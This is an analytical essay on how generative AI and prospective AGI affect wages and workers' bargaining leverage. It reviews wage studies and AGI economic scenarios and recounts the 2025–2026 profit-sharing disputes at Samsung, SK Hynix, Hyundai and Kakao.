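Most of the automation in those data replaced factory and clerical work. The closest study of generative AI's effect on pay is *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, by Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026). They ranked US occupations by exposure, the share of tasks that a language model could do or speed up, and followed wages before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They compared more and less exposed occupations within the same industry and year and, in a second dataset built from online career profiles and job advertisements, within the same firm. Shocks to a whole industry or firm therefore can't explain the result. They also controlled for how well each occupation suits remote work.

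By 2025, median hourly pay in highly exposed occupations (the 90th percentile) had fallen 4.9% relative to barely exposed ones (the 10th percentile). By 2026 the gap was 8.7% for advertised pay and 10.8% for starting pay, though the data company estimates starting pay partly from job titles and employers. Azar and colleagues detected no change in employment. Relative starting pay fell about 7.5% in junior positions and 3.2% in middle ones, with no clear fall in senior ones.

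Workers in exposed jobs also had fewer other jobs to move to. Their rate of moving straight to another job fell by 2.8 percentage points, or 29% of its earlier level, while moves into long spells without work didn't increase. Their decisions to leave also became less sensitive to pay, so a firm can underpay them without losing many. Across the whole sample, a 1% higher wage goes with about 2.3% fewer departures. Under a textbook rule that Azar and colleagues use only as an illustration, this means a worker gets about 82 cents of each extra dollar they bring in, close to the German figure of 79 cents.

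Payroll records show almost the reverse of what the threat effect predicts, which is falling pay with steady employment. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month up to June 2026, using data from the payroll company ADP. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% after November 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while it grew about 10% in the less exposed ones. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones, and this shortfall was 15% a year earlier. It comes mainly from reduced hiring and is largest where people use AI to replace tasks. Older workers had no comparable gap, and base pay hardly adjusted.

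The two studies' findings on jobs are more compatible than they seem. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found no widespread job losses, and a drop among the youngest workers might not show up in the totals that Azar and colleagues used. The findings on pay are harder to reconcile. Employers may offer new hires less without cutting anyone's current salary, which would explain why starting pay fell most. But it wouldn't explain the 4.9% figure, which covers everyone in the occupation.

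Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators, not causal estimates. Some of the gaps between occupations opened before ChatGPT. The estimates shrink after allowing for the education each occupation requires, and national surveys show a weaker pattern than the ADP data. Other evidence is mixed. A Danish study cited in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) found no measurable effect of chatbots on earnings, even in workplaces where nearly everyone used them. Equitable Growth's *Workplace exposure to artificial intelligence is higher among U.S. workers* reports slightly higher hourly wages for people in exposed jobs, but it compares pay levels and doesn't show how pay has changed.

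### Interest rates, recessions and falling demand

Frank and colleagues doubt that AI raised the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations. Using monthly unemployment insurance claims, they found that this risk began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, and levelled off afterwards. The rise followed the Federal Reserve's interest rate. Once they allowed exposed occupations to respond more strongly to interest rates, the launch of ChatGPT explained almost nothing further. Job postings in these occupations also began to fall before ChatGPT, and have fallen roughly in parallel for junior and senior roles since spring 2022, according to a study by Iscenko and Millet that *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reviews.

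Rising interest rates are a serious problem for any before-and-after comparison, including the one by Azar and colleagues. They use yearly data with 2022 as the last year before treatment, so a slump that began with rising rates would look much like one that began with ChatGPT. Their best answer is a stricter test that compares workers in the same detailed occupation and year whose exposure differs between firms and cities, and it still shows a fall in wages. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the gap for young workers kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. Unemployment claims can't capture a threat effect, because the workers it harms still have their jobs.

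Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, compared the recent decline in young workers' employment with what followed the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09. In government records, employment of young workers in exposed industries has fallen about 16% relative to older workers and other industries. The same calculation gives falls of 15% to 18% for the two earlier episodes, before generative AI existed. Older workers' employment in exposed jobs also shrank in those slumps, but it has held up this time. Meng and Chen conclude that it isn't possible to tell from such totals why employers hired fewer young people.

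Lower pay caused by AI doesn't prove that employers are using it as a threat, because they may just need fewer workers. Falling demand for workers should reduce both vacancies and wages, while in Leduc and Liu's model the threat of automation lowers wages and makes opening new vacancies more attractive to employers. Steady employment doesn't prove that the threat is the cause either. Workers can't change occupation quickly, so a drop in demand may lower their pay before it lowers employment.

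Whose pay falls is a better clue to whether the threat of automation or falling demand is the cause. The threat can only reduce rent, the part of pay above what a worker could earn elsewhere, so it should lower pay most for people with large rents, especially experienced workers. Falling demand can lower everyone's pay, including that of the lowest paid. Azar and colleagues found the largest pay cuts in junior positions, which fits falling demand better, unless AI can so far replace only junior work and the threat to senior staff isn't yet believable.

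An experiment could test more directly whether the threat of automation lowers pay. Frank and colleagues describe one in which employers who saw evidence of what AI can do raised their estimates of how much white-collar work it could automate but didn't change their hiring plans. Repeating it with a question about the salary they would offer would come close to isolating the effect of the threat.

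### When passable work becomes easy

Pay can also fall without any threat to replace the worker. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, model a firm that can't observe how hard a worker tries. Suppose careful work always earns the firm 100, and passable work earns it 100 half the time and nothing otherwise. The worker needs 30 to make up for the effort of careful work, and 10 for passable work. The firm pays only when the work succeeds. A wage of 40 is just enough to get careful work, because either choice then leaves the worker 10 better off on average. The firm makes 60.

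Now AI cuts the effort of careful work to 29 and of passable work to 2. At a wage of 40, the worker would rather let the tool produce something passable. To get careful work, the firm would have to pay 54, leaving a profit of 46. It makes more, 48, by accepting passable work and paying an average of 2 to cover the effort. The worker's gain drops from 10 to nothing and the firm's profit from 60 to 48, even though AI has made both kinds of work easier. The firm can't prevent this if workers adopt the tool on their own to save effort.

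The outcome reverses if the worker has a decent alternative. With another job that would leave the worker 10 better off, passable work would cost the firm 12 and earn it only 38. The firm would keep the good job, and the wage would rise from 40 to 54. Fahn and colleagues add that the damage can spread between firms. As good jobs become less profitable, firms create fewer of them, workers' alternatives get worse, and more employers switch to bad jobs. They offer no data on how often this happens. In their model, the same technology can raise or lower pay, depending on the worker's alternatives.

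### Employer power or technology

The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, has long argued that technology is not to blame for slow wage growth. Bivens and Zipperer (2024), in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, say that technology determines how fast output grows, while policy and institutions determine who gets the gains. They attribute slow wage growth since 1979 to the decline of unions, a low minimum wage and long periods of high unemployment. In the late 1990s the internet spread and productivity grew quickly, yet ordinary workers' pay also rose because unemployment was low. Other rich countries had the same computers and robots after 2000, but only the United States had a steep drop in employment among people without degrees.

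Bivens and Zipperer also cite the electronic "black box" in long-haul trucks. Regulators wanted it to check that drivers rested, but employers now use it to avoid paying for time when the truck isn't moving. Drivers could use the same device to prove that they had queued for hours at a port and should be paid for that time. Bivens and Zipperer think a strong union would have refused the device or turned it to the drivers' advantage.

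In a perfectly competitive labour market, workers would earn no rent, so the threat of automation could take nothing from them. Robots strengthened German employers' bargaining position only where unions were weak. Parolin's *Automation and occupational wage trends*, an OECD working paper covering 15 countries and the 50 US states since the 1980s, finds that pay in automatable occupations fell further behind where fewer workers had collective agreements.

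But Bivens and Zipperer also claim that anyone who blames technology for inequality must be assuming a competitive labour market. Acemoglu and Restrepo's model doesn't assume one, since it includes rents, and they still attribute about half of the rise in inequality between groups to automation, mostly because it lowered demand for the affected workers. Bivens and Zipperer could reply that the pay advantage of college graduates has hardly grown since 2000, although computers kept spreading. That is a good argument against the idea that technology always favours graduates, but a weaker one against explanations based on the automation of particular tasks.

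Technology can itself weaken workers in wage talks. Cauvel and Pacitti (2021), in *Bargaining Power, Structural Change, and the Falling U.S. Labor Share*, argue that technology, globalisation and other commonly cited causes all reduced labour's share mainly by making it more costly to lose a job. If so, employer power and technology aren't competing explanations for the decline.

Stronger unions would help with some of this, but winning higher pay alone can backfire. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's account, a union that wins a wage well above the market makes its members' jobs the most attractive to automate. It needs a say over automation, or enough flexibility to accept lower pay to keep jobs. Workers may want a union's protection. In a US survey by Golin and Rauh, reported in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, people who feared losing their job to robots or AI were more likely to say they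 intended to join a union, though stating that intention is easier than organising a union.

In a May 2026 discussion summarised by the Economic Policy Institute (2026), Bivens and Zipperer still put their level of alarm about AI at "pretty low" until proven otherwise. The history they rely on covers technologies that left most work to people, so it is a poor guide to machines that could do nearly all of it. Asked what should happen if they were wrong and AI did devalue labour, they said that ownership would have to be redistributed.

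## What leverage workers keep when AI can do most work

If AI could do nearly all economically valuable work, people might keep their jobs and even earn more than they do now, but be unable to win anything by striking. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025), a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, works out how this could happen. The paper starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every kind of useful work given enough compute.

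### Work that growth depends on

Restrepo assumes that a finite amount of compute can replace a person at any task, and that the world's stock of compute keeps growing without limit. He calls work a bottleneck if keeping the amount of it fixed would stop the economy growing or make the price of that work rise without limit. Likely examples are producing food and energy, delivering goods and doing science. Work is supplementary if everything else could keep growing without more of it. His examples include hospitality, crafts, customer support and perhaps academic economics.

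Workers' leverage in a strike depends on whether their work is a bottleneck in the ordinary sense, meaning that production stops without it and nobody can soon replace it. Customer support may be supplementary over decades, but an airline whose support staff walk out today still has trouble rebooking its passengers.

Suppose only people delivered goods while AI did everything else. The quantity of goods would multiply without a matching rise in deliveries, so each extra delivery would become more valuable until it was worth using compute for deliveries too. The same reasoning applies to every bottleneck, so AI ends up doing at least part of the work in each one. Some supplementary work may still be done only by people, because compute is more useful elsewhere.

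This changes how people and machines combine. Today they multiply each other's output, since a better machine makes the person running it more valuable. Once AI can do all the bottleneck work, their contributions simply add up:

output = value of a unit of compute × (total compute + compute needed to replace all workers)

Once AI can do most work, supplementary work that only people do still adds some output. It pays less than the compute needed to replace it would cost, because otherwise firms would automate it. Output then grows at the same rate as compute, and the number of people working hardly affects it.

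### The compute ceiling on wages

An employer in this economy won't pay a person more than it would cost to rent the compute to do the same job. Suppose a chip performing 10^15 calculations a second rents for $2 an hour. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 calculations a second. If AI needed as much compute as a brain, replacing one person would take between 10 and 1,000 of these chips, which would cap pay at somewhere between $20 and $2,000 an hour.

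The brain is a poor guide to how much compute a particular task needs, though. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) point out that a computer adds two numbers in one operation, while a brain probably uses the equivalent of billions. If AI could keep a company's books with a single chip costing $2 an hour, bookkeepers could earn at most $2 an hour for that work. They would then move to whichever of their skills takes the most compute to copy. If advising worried clients took 12 chips, they could earn up to $24 an hour for it.

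If chip rents fell to 20 cents an hour, the adviser's ceiling would fall to $2.40. But cheaper compute would also make goods cheaper, so the lower wage might buy as much as before. Restrepo argues that total wages, measured by what they can buy, can't end up below their level before AGI, because workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before. In a competitive economy, moving them there can't raise total output, so they must already be adding at least that much where they are, and their wages reflect it. This holds only for workers as a whole, so people with skills that AI can copy at low cost can still lose a lot. The argument also fails if the zone has to compete with data centres for land or energy.

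### Higher pay and a smaller share

Labour's share of income in this economy can't exceed people's share of all compute, where each person counts as the compute needed to replace them. On the low estimate for the brain, eight billion people count as 8 × 10^25 calculations a second. Restrepo puts the capacity of all existing computers at about 10^21, or 80,000 times less. Machine compute would have to double just over 16 times to match that, and labour's share could then be at most 50%. Another seven doublings would bring the limit below 1%. This would happen sooner if AI needed far less compute than a brain.

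Wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls, just as the bookkeepers' pay rose while their share of the firm's income fell. In the version of the model in which AI also does science, wages keep rising indefinitely because discoveries make each unit of compute more productive, and likewise each person who does work that compute could do. Output grows faster than wages because the amount of compute also increases, so the labour share again tends to zero.

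Neither wages nor labour's share of income measures workers' leverage. A worker paid as much as the equivalent compute would cost could earn $2,000 an hour and still be unable to win more by threatening to stop work, because the employer could buy the compute instead. But a few technicians whose wages are 2% of a plant's income may be able to shut it down, and Korean chip workers have used a similar position to win a share of AI profits.

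### Two sets of scenarios

Restrepo describes an end state that may be decades away, and Korinek and Suh simulate the transition to it. In their model, tasks differ in how much compute they take, and machines can handle more complex ones each year. Workers can do every task. Tasks are hard to substitute for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, so when one task's price rises 1% relative to another's, firms cut their relative use of it by only 0.5%. Workers start with 66% of income.

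| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise roughly in line with output |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the end |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, the rest slowly | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

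Output grows about 2% a year under business as usual and eventually 18% a year in the baseline AGI scenario. Wages collapse before machines can do everything because displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks. In another of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten units of capital per worker and tasks that are even harder to substitute for one another, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks. By the time machines can do 91%, wages have fallen about 85%. Building more machines raises wages by making the remaining human tasks more valuable, which explains the recovery in the last scenario.

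Korinek also co-wrote Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which presents three scenarios ending in 2030 and assigns them no probabilities. The scenarios assume that AI affects only cognitive jobs (management, professional, sales and office work), which make up 62% of US employment.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
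| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | over 100% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive jobs | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
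| Wage in other jobs | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the extreme scenario, the average wage rises by almost a tenth while labour's share of income falls by 15 percentage points. So many people lose their jobs that total labour income is only 0.5% higher than it would have been without AI, while capital income is 81% higher.

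These wage figures depend heavily on how quickly investors can add chips and other capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that the stock of capital grows by 3% for each 1% rise in its return, a number nobody has measured for AI. If it grew by only 1%, the average wage in the extreme scenario would be 9.2% below its path without AI. If capital were available without limit at the present return, the wage would be 30.1% above that path.

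They also assume that pay in cognitive jobs closes half the gap to its market level each year. If it closed only a tenth of the gap each year, those who kept their cognitive jobs would earn 2.8% more than without AI, but 24% of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If pay adjusted immediately, unemployment would be 2.6% and cognitive wages would fall 42%. A union that defended only pay would face a similar trade-off between wages and jobs.

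Neither set of scenarios includes bargaining. Workers earn what one more worker would add to output, except where pay is slow to adjust. The scenarios are therefore evidence about how the gains would be divided by default, but they don't show how much a strike could change that division.

### Robots, preferences and law

Physical work is the obvious place for people to keep an advantage. Korinek and colleagues leave out rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason they don't go past 2030. The 33.6% pay rise they estimate outside cognitive jobs depends on that omission. Electricians and nurses would have more bargaining power if robots came slowly. But high pay is a reason to build the robots, a point that Nottingham, in a short essay on Korinek and Suh's scenarios, credits to the economist Phil Trammell. Even an endless supply of new and more complex tasks might therefore not protect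 labour's share of income.

People may also prefer a human for some jobs. Restrepo doubts that this preference would always prevent automation. He asks who would still insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the best in the world, never got tired and knew the patient perfectly. Korinek and Suh similarly argue that human judges could become hard to defend if AI judges were clearly fairer. Even where the preference lasts, it gives workers little leverage. If live musicians went on strike, for example, audiences would miss their concerts but the rest of the economy would carry on.

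A legal requirement can give workers much more leverage, as in the earlier example of a doctor's signature on every AI-written diagnosis. But such rules become more expensive to keep. Korinek and Suh simulate a government that limits automation to make wages grow as fast as possible. In the 20-year scenario, the limit starts to bind in year 14, and from then on wages grow steadily instead of collapsing. The lost output is small at first but eventually reaches almost everything the economy could have produced. Firms would have more to gain from repeal every year, and workers would need political power to resist them, which may be hard to keep once the economy no longer needs their work.

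### How easily AI replaces labour

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) is more reassuring about wages. In its model, AI lowers wages only if the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI exceeds about 3. More AI takes over some of what workers do, but it also raises output and makes the remaining work more valuable. The second effect is larger unless firms can very easily substitute AI for labour. The threshold is 1 divided by physical capital's share of income, which Yango sets at 0.33. The model uses an elasticity of 2, and the estimates Yango cites for labour and ordinary capital range from 0.4 to 1.3, but direct estimates for AI are scarce.

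Even here, labour's share can shrink towards zero. In one scenario, labour and AI start out contributing equally, and the effective amount of AI then grows 100-fold while hours and other capital stay the same. With an elasticity of substitution between labour and AI of 2, Yango's production formula gives a 79% wage increase, but labour's share of production costs falls from 34% to 6%. With an elasticity of 4, the wage falls by 26%.

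The estimates that support a low elasticity of substitution come from economies in which only people could do many of the tasks, so they are limited evidence about AI that can do all of them. Korinek and Suh also assume that tasks are hard to substitute for one another, but in their model a machine that can do a task is a perfect substitute for a person at that task. Once machines can do every task, they are perfect substitutes for labour as a whole. Yango's threshold is therefore a good argument against expecting average wages to fall early, but a weak argument about wages after that point.

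Limited supplies of land, minerals and energy could make things worse for workers. Korinek and Suh add to their model an input in fixed supply that takes 10% of income. Even with the slow automation of their business-as-usual scenario, wages then peak after about 10 years, and from year 25 a worker earns no more than a unit of capital does, because the fixed input holds back investment. Restrepo is more optimistic. He expects AI to find more usable land and energy, and argues that the total of wages and land income would still rise. But wages could fall even as that total rises, which would leave workers who own no land worse off.

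### What a strike would stop

If half the workforce stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but Restrepo concludes that in the limit case, where AI can do all essential work, nobody would miss them. Workers' leverage need not decline smoothly between those two points, because the strength of a strike depends on what the stoppage destroys.

Suppose a factory makes a product in ten steps and can't sell it until all ten are done. The factory earns $100,000 a day before wages. Machines do seven of the steps, and each of the other three needs ten people, who could earn $200 a day elsewhere. If neither the owner nor the workers earn anything during a strike and both sides are equally patient, the delay theory of bargaining predicts that they split the $100,000 evenly.

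| Steps that need people | Workers | Payroll at $200 a day | Share of income | Daily loss in a strike | Possible pay per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 30 | $6,000 | 6% | $100,000 | $1,667 |
| One | 10 | $2,000 | 2% | $100,000 | $5,000 |
| None | 0 | $0 | 0% | $0 | None |

When the firm automates two of the three human steps, payroll at ordinary wages drops by two-thirds, but a strike does as much damage as before. The ten remaining workers could each ask for three times as much. When the firm automates the last step, the strike threat disappears. Real unions seldom win half of a firm's income, but the pattern would be the same if they won a tenth.

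Pay can drop while all ten workers are still employed. If an AI system could do the last step badly, but well enough for the firm to earn $90,000 a day during a strike, the firm and the workers would have only $10,000 a day to split evenly, and each worker would get $500. If it could keep the firm earning $96,000, each worker would get only the $200 they could earn elsewhere.

The workers' leverage also depends on how long the firm would need to replace them. If it needed 30 days to get a replacement working, a strike could cost it up to $3 million, but if it needed one day, a strike could cost it at most $100,000. A large raise would also lead the firm to automate their jobs sooner, because at $5,000 a day each, the ten workers would cost it about $18 million a year.

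The example assumes that nobody else can do the last step. In Korinek and Suh's model, any worker can do the remaining tasks, so wages fall by 85% even though 9% of tasks still need people. Without those tasks the economy would produce nothing, so a general strike would be as damaging as ever. But a single worker who quit would reduce output very little, and employers would have many possible replacements for each striker. In the extreme scenario for 2030, nearly a fifth of cognitive workers are looking for jobs. To use the leverage that remains, workers would need a rare skill, a licence, or a union covering almost everyone who could do the work.

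Whether workers lose their leverage gradually depends on what holds automation back. If the methods exist but compute is scarce, Restrepo finds that wages change smoothly. An employer would have to take chips away from other profitable work to replace strikers, so a strike would still hurt. If compute is plentiful but a method is missing, a worker's pay drops at once to the compute ceiling (the cost of the compute needed to do the same work) when AI masters the last task they can do. The employer is likely to know before the worker does, because it runs the trials.

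## Korean chip workers and their share of AI profits

AI data centres need large amounts of memory, the chips that hold data for the processors. Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all advanced memory, which is so scarce that they can charge far more than it costs to make. In 2025 and 2026, workers at the two Korean companies demanded part of that profit and won roughly a tenth of it. Their disputes are a good test of how much workers at a bottleneck can get, because customers had almost nowhere else to buy memory if production stopped. They are weaker evidence about a time when AI can do the work, since people still run these plants.

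### SK Hynix's bonus pool

In 2025, SK Hynix agreed to put 10% of its operating profit into a bonus pool every year and to remove the cap of 1,000% of base pay on each person's bonus. Staff would get 80% of the bonus in cash immediately and the rest over the next two years. Both sides promised to keep these rules for ten years, according to 권 (2026), in *SK하이닉스, 성과급 절반 이상 주식 지급 제안…적자 시 임금 조정도*.

Then the AI boom multiplied the profit. Some brokers expect SK Hynix to make 250 trillion won in 2026, which would put about 25 trillion won in the bonus pool. 권 and 황 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 노조, '현금 성과급' 요구 확산...사측 "후속 일정 협의"(종합)*, divide that pool among the company's 34,466 staff and get roughly 700 million won each before tax, or about $460,000 at the May 2026 exchange rate.

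The union at Samsung said that SK Hynix's bonuses the year before had been more than three times Samsung's (Sobhan 2026, *Samsung avoids strike as workers approve massive bonus deal*). The union grew from about 6,300 members in September 2025 to over 76,000 in April 2026 (JURIST, *Samsung Electronics reaches last-minute wage deal with labor union*). It is the first union to have a majority of Samsung's roughly 130,000 staff in South Korea.

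### The strike threat at Samsung

Samsung's union asked for 15% of operating profit with no ceiling on individual bonuses. Management offered 10% and wanted to keep the existing ceiling. About 48,000 members were ready to strike for 18 days from 21 May 2026. Samsung accounts for about a quarter of South Korea's exports, so the government also had a large stake. On the afternoon before the strike was due to start, the labour minister, Kim Young-hoon, took over the mediation, which is very unusual for a dispute at a single company. The two sides settled about 90 minutes before the deadline, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung strike averted as labor, management reach tentative deal*.

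Union members approved the deal a week later, with 73.7% of 62,616 voters in favour. Samsung will set aside 10.5% of its chip division's operating profit each year for a new bonus. The scheme runs for at least ten years but pays out only if the division makes more than 200 trillion won a year from 2026 to 2028, and more than 100 trillion won a year from 2029 to 2035.

News reports differed over whether Samsung pays the bonus in cash or shares because there are two bonuses. Quartz describes a cash bonus of up to 50% of annual salary, plus the new pool, which is paid in Samsung shares. Staff receive a third of the shares immediately, another third after a year and the last third after two years. JURIST puts the pool at 11.5% to 12% of profit, a figure that probably includes the cash bonus. If all of the roughly 78,000 eligible workers earned 80 million won a year and got the full cash bonus,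 that bonus would cost Samsung about 3 trillion won, or roughly 1% of its likely chip profit in 2026.

### What one memory worker receives

A Samsung memory worker with a base salary of 80 million won would get a bonus of about 626 million won ($416,000) for 2026, according to a union source quoted in *Samsung strike averted but bonuses of $416,000 for some stoke concern* (Shim and Yang, 2026). The bonus would be nearly eight times the worker's base salary, with at most 40 million won paid in cash and the rest in shares.

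The chip division made a profit of 142.9 trillion won in the first half of 2026, including 89.2 trillion in the second quarter. If it kept up the second-quarter pace, it would make about 320 trillion won over the year, or 4.1 billion won for each of its 78,000 staff. The new pool would then be about 34 trillion won, an average of 430 million won each. The union source's example is higher, so it must be based on a bigger profit or a bigger share of the pool for memory staff. On these figures, Samsung's owners would keep about 88% of the chip profit before tax, after both bonuses.

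Removing the ceiling mattered far more than the final percentage. The two sides started 5 points apart on the percentage, and Samsung moved by only half a point. But if management had kept the ceiling that still applies to the cash bonus, the same worker could have received at most 40 million won, however large the pool. Removing it was worth up to 586 million won to that worker.

Besides memory, the division includes two smaller businesses, which design other chips and make them for outside customers. Only memory was profitable in the first quarter of 2026. The union wanted equal bonuses for all chip staff, but from 2027 the deal gives 60% of the pool to profitable businesses and spreads 40% across the whole division.

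### Why the leverage was high

Chip plants run day and night, and each batch of chips goes through hundreds of steps over many weeks, so a stoppage can ruin work already under way. Korea JoongAng Daily put Samsung's possible losses from the strike at up to 100 trillion won, which looks like an extreme case. The chip division was earning about 1 trillion won a day that quarter, so 18 days without any production would have cost it about 18 trillion won in profit, plus the value of any ruined chips. Even the lower figure comes to over 360 million won per striker, while a striker earning 80 million won a year would have lost only about 4 million won in pay.

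Samsung also had little chance of replacing the strikers. Korean labour law makes it hard to dismiss staff, and a recent change to the law gave unions more rights. Customers were short of memory chips and couldn't easily wait for the dispute to end or switch to another supplier.

The 700 million won bonus at SK Hynix also strengthened the Samsung workers' position. SK Hynix makes the same product, and its bonus was clearly better than Samsung's capped one, so under the outside-option principle it could push up pay at Samsung. Most Samsung workers could not have moved to SK Hynix, which has fewer than half as many staff as Samsung's chip division. But Samsung would have struggled to keep its most sought-after engineers, and the other workers now knew what a memory maker could afford to pay.

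The Samsung workers got only about a tenth of the profit, while the workers in the earlier example of a ten-step factory got half because they could stop all production. A strike at Samsung probably would not have done that. Even if all 48,000 strikers had come from the chip division, about 30,000 of its staff would have stayed at work. The union's full demand was also expensive enough for Samsung to have reason to resist it. Raising the workers' share from 10.5% to 15% would have cost about 14 trillion won a year for ten years at 2026 profits. An 18-day strike might have cost not much more than one year of the increase.

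Courts can also weaken strikes. At Samsung Biologics, a sister company that makes medicines, a court ruled that nine production processes must keep running during disputes, up from three, according to Kim's (2026) *Court curbs Samsung Biologics union's second strike, expanding ban to 9 processes*.

### Phone and appliance workers

Staff in Samsung's other main division, which makes phones, televisions and appliances, got shares worth about 6 million won each, around a hundredth of what a memory worker could expect. In the National Samsung Electronics Union, whose members mostly worked outside the chip division, only 21.1% voted for the deal. About 18,000 people left the largest union, which lost its majority on 4 June, according to Tech Times' *Samsung First-Ever Majority Union Collapses* (2026). Many device workers joined a rival, the Samsung Electronics Company Union, which had 28,569 members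 by mid-July, equal to about 55% of the device division's workforce, according to South China Morning Post's *US$402,000 bonus splits Samsung device and chip workers* (2026).

The device workers had helped give the largest union its majority, but they added little to its threat. Their division made 2.1 trillion won in the first half of 2026, about 12 billion won a day, while the chip division made about 790 billion won a day. Samsung also defends the pay gap by pointing to the divisions' results. The head of the device division told staff in August that rewards should follow business results (Lee 2026, *Samsung's semiconductor-consumer divide deepens from pay dispute to labor talks*).

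The device workers can fairly reply that their division's profits once helped pay for investment in chips and carry the chip business through its loss-making years. They can also reply that the boom enriching the chip staff hurts them, because Samsung's phones and televisions need memory too. The device division's profit was 8 trillion won in the first half of 2025. Kim Dae-jong, a business professor at Sejong University, expects that the chip cycle could turn in about five years and reverse the gap.

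The Samsung Electronics Company Union wants the equivalent of 1,000 Samsung shares for each device worker. That would cost more than 12 trillion won, nearly six times what the device division earned in the first half of the year. The money would have to come from chip profits, which device workers can't interrupt by striking, so their leverage is weaker than their arguments.

The largest union has since become more openly a chip workers' union. In August it said that it would not bargain jointly with the other unions in 2027, and in September it limited membership to chip staff. It has also been trying to win over staff in the two smaller chip businesses, as Lee (2026) reports in *Samsung Union Courts Non-Memory Staff to Regain Majority Amid Pushback*.

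### Hyundai, Kakao and others

Unions in other industries soon asked for similar deals. Unions at HD Hyundai Heavy Industries and the telecoms company LG Uplus demanded at least 30% of operating profit, and workers at Hanwha Aerospace wanted an end to bonus ceilings, according to The Straits Times' *Samsung’s $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026). At Samsung SDS, the group's IT services company, a new union signed up a majority of staff within a day of its launch (Nam, 2026, *Samsung SDS faces collective bargaining demands from fledgling union*).

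Hyundai Motor's union went furthest, because it also demanded a veto over investment in new technology. Hyundai plans to use Atlas, a humanoid robot made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, at a factory in the US state of Georgia from 2028 and then at other plants. The union said that "not a single robot can enter the factory without agreement". It also asked for guaranteed jobs and 30% of the previous year's net profit, more than 3 trillion won. More than 86% of its roughly 40,000 members voted to strike, according to Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*.

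The union struck for 60 hours, including its first full-day strike in ten years. This cost Hyundai about 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won in sales, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026), though a later report put the lost sales at just over 1 trillion won. Under the August deal, Hyundai will inform the union about new technology but did not agree to seek the union's consent, and it will hire 500 technical workers over two years (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production*). Hyundai will use the robots first in Georgia, where a strike in Korea can't stop them.

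| Workers | Main demand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung chips | 15% of operating profit, no ceiling | 10.5%, no ceiling, in shares |
| Samsung devices | 1,000 shares each | About 6 million won each in shares; further demand refused |
| Hyundai Motor | 30% of net profit, veto over robots | 400% of base pay plus 12.7 million won and 15 shares; information about new technology |
| Kakao | Up to 15% of operating profit | 6.3% raise and 3 million won |

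Staff at Kakao, which runs South Korea's largest messaging service, went on strike in June for the first time in the company's history. They ended up with a one-off payment of about $2,100, according to Telecompaper's *Kakao workers approve new wage deal with 6.3% pay hike*. A messaging service can run for some time without its staff, so a short strike does it little damage.

Employers' profits may help explain these differences, alongside bottleneck power. Hyundai's union stopped production and hurt the company, but operating profit had already fallen 30.8% in the first quarter, partly because of US tariffs, so there was less to share. Only the chip workers could threaten serious damage to an employer with exceptional profits. We can't tell from these cases how much each factor mattered.

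Micron's workers in Taiwan may be a closer comparison, since they make the same product for the third large supplier. In September, their union rejected an offer that included a one-off bonus of up to 1 million Taiwan dollars (about 43 million won). It wanted 15% of Micron's worldwide operating profit every year and threatened a strike vote, according to 권 and 황 (2026), *삼성·SK·마이크론, AI 호황에 커진 '성과급 셈법'*.

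### The case against the bonuses

Bumki Son, an economist at Barclays, called the deals almost "a free option for the workers". A free option lets its holder gain if things go well and lose nothing if they go badly. Korean workers now share the profits in a boom and have secure jobs in a slump, while shareholders bear the losses.

This is mostly right about salaries and jobs, but the bonus is risky. If Samsung's chip division makes a profit of 201 trillion won, its staff divide about 21 trillion, or 270 million won each, but if it makes 199 trillion, they get nothing from the pool. They also receive two-thirds of the shares later, when the shares may be worth less. But the workers didn't accept lower salaries in exchange for the bonus, since the same deal raised pay by an average of 6.2%.

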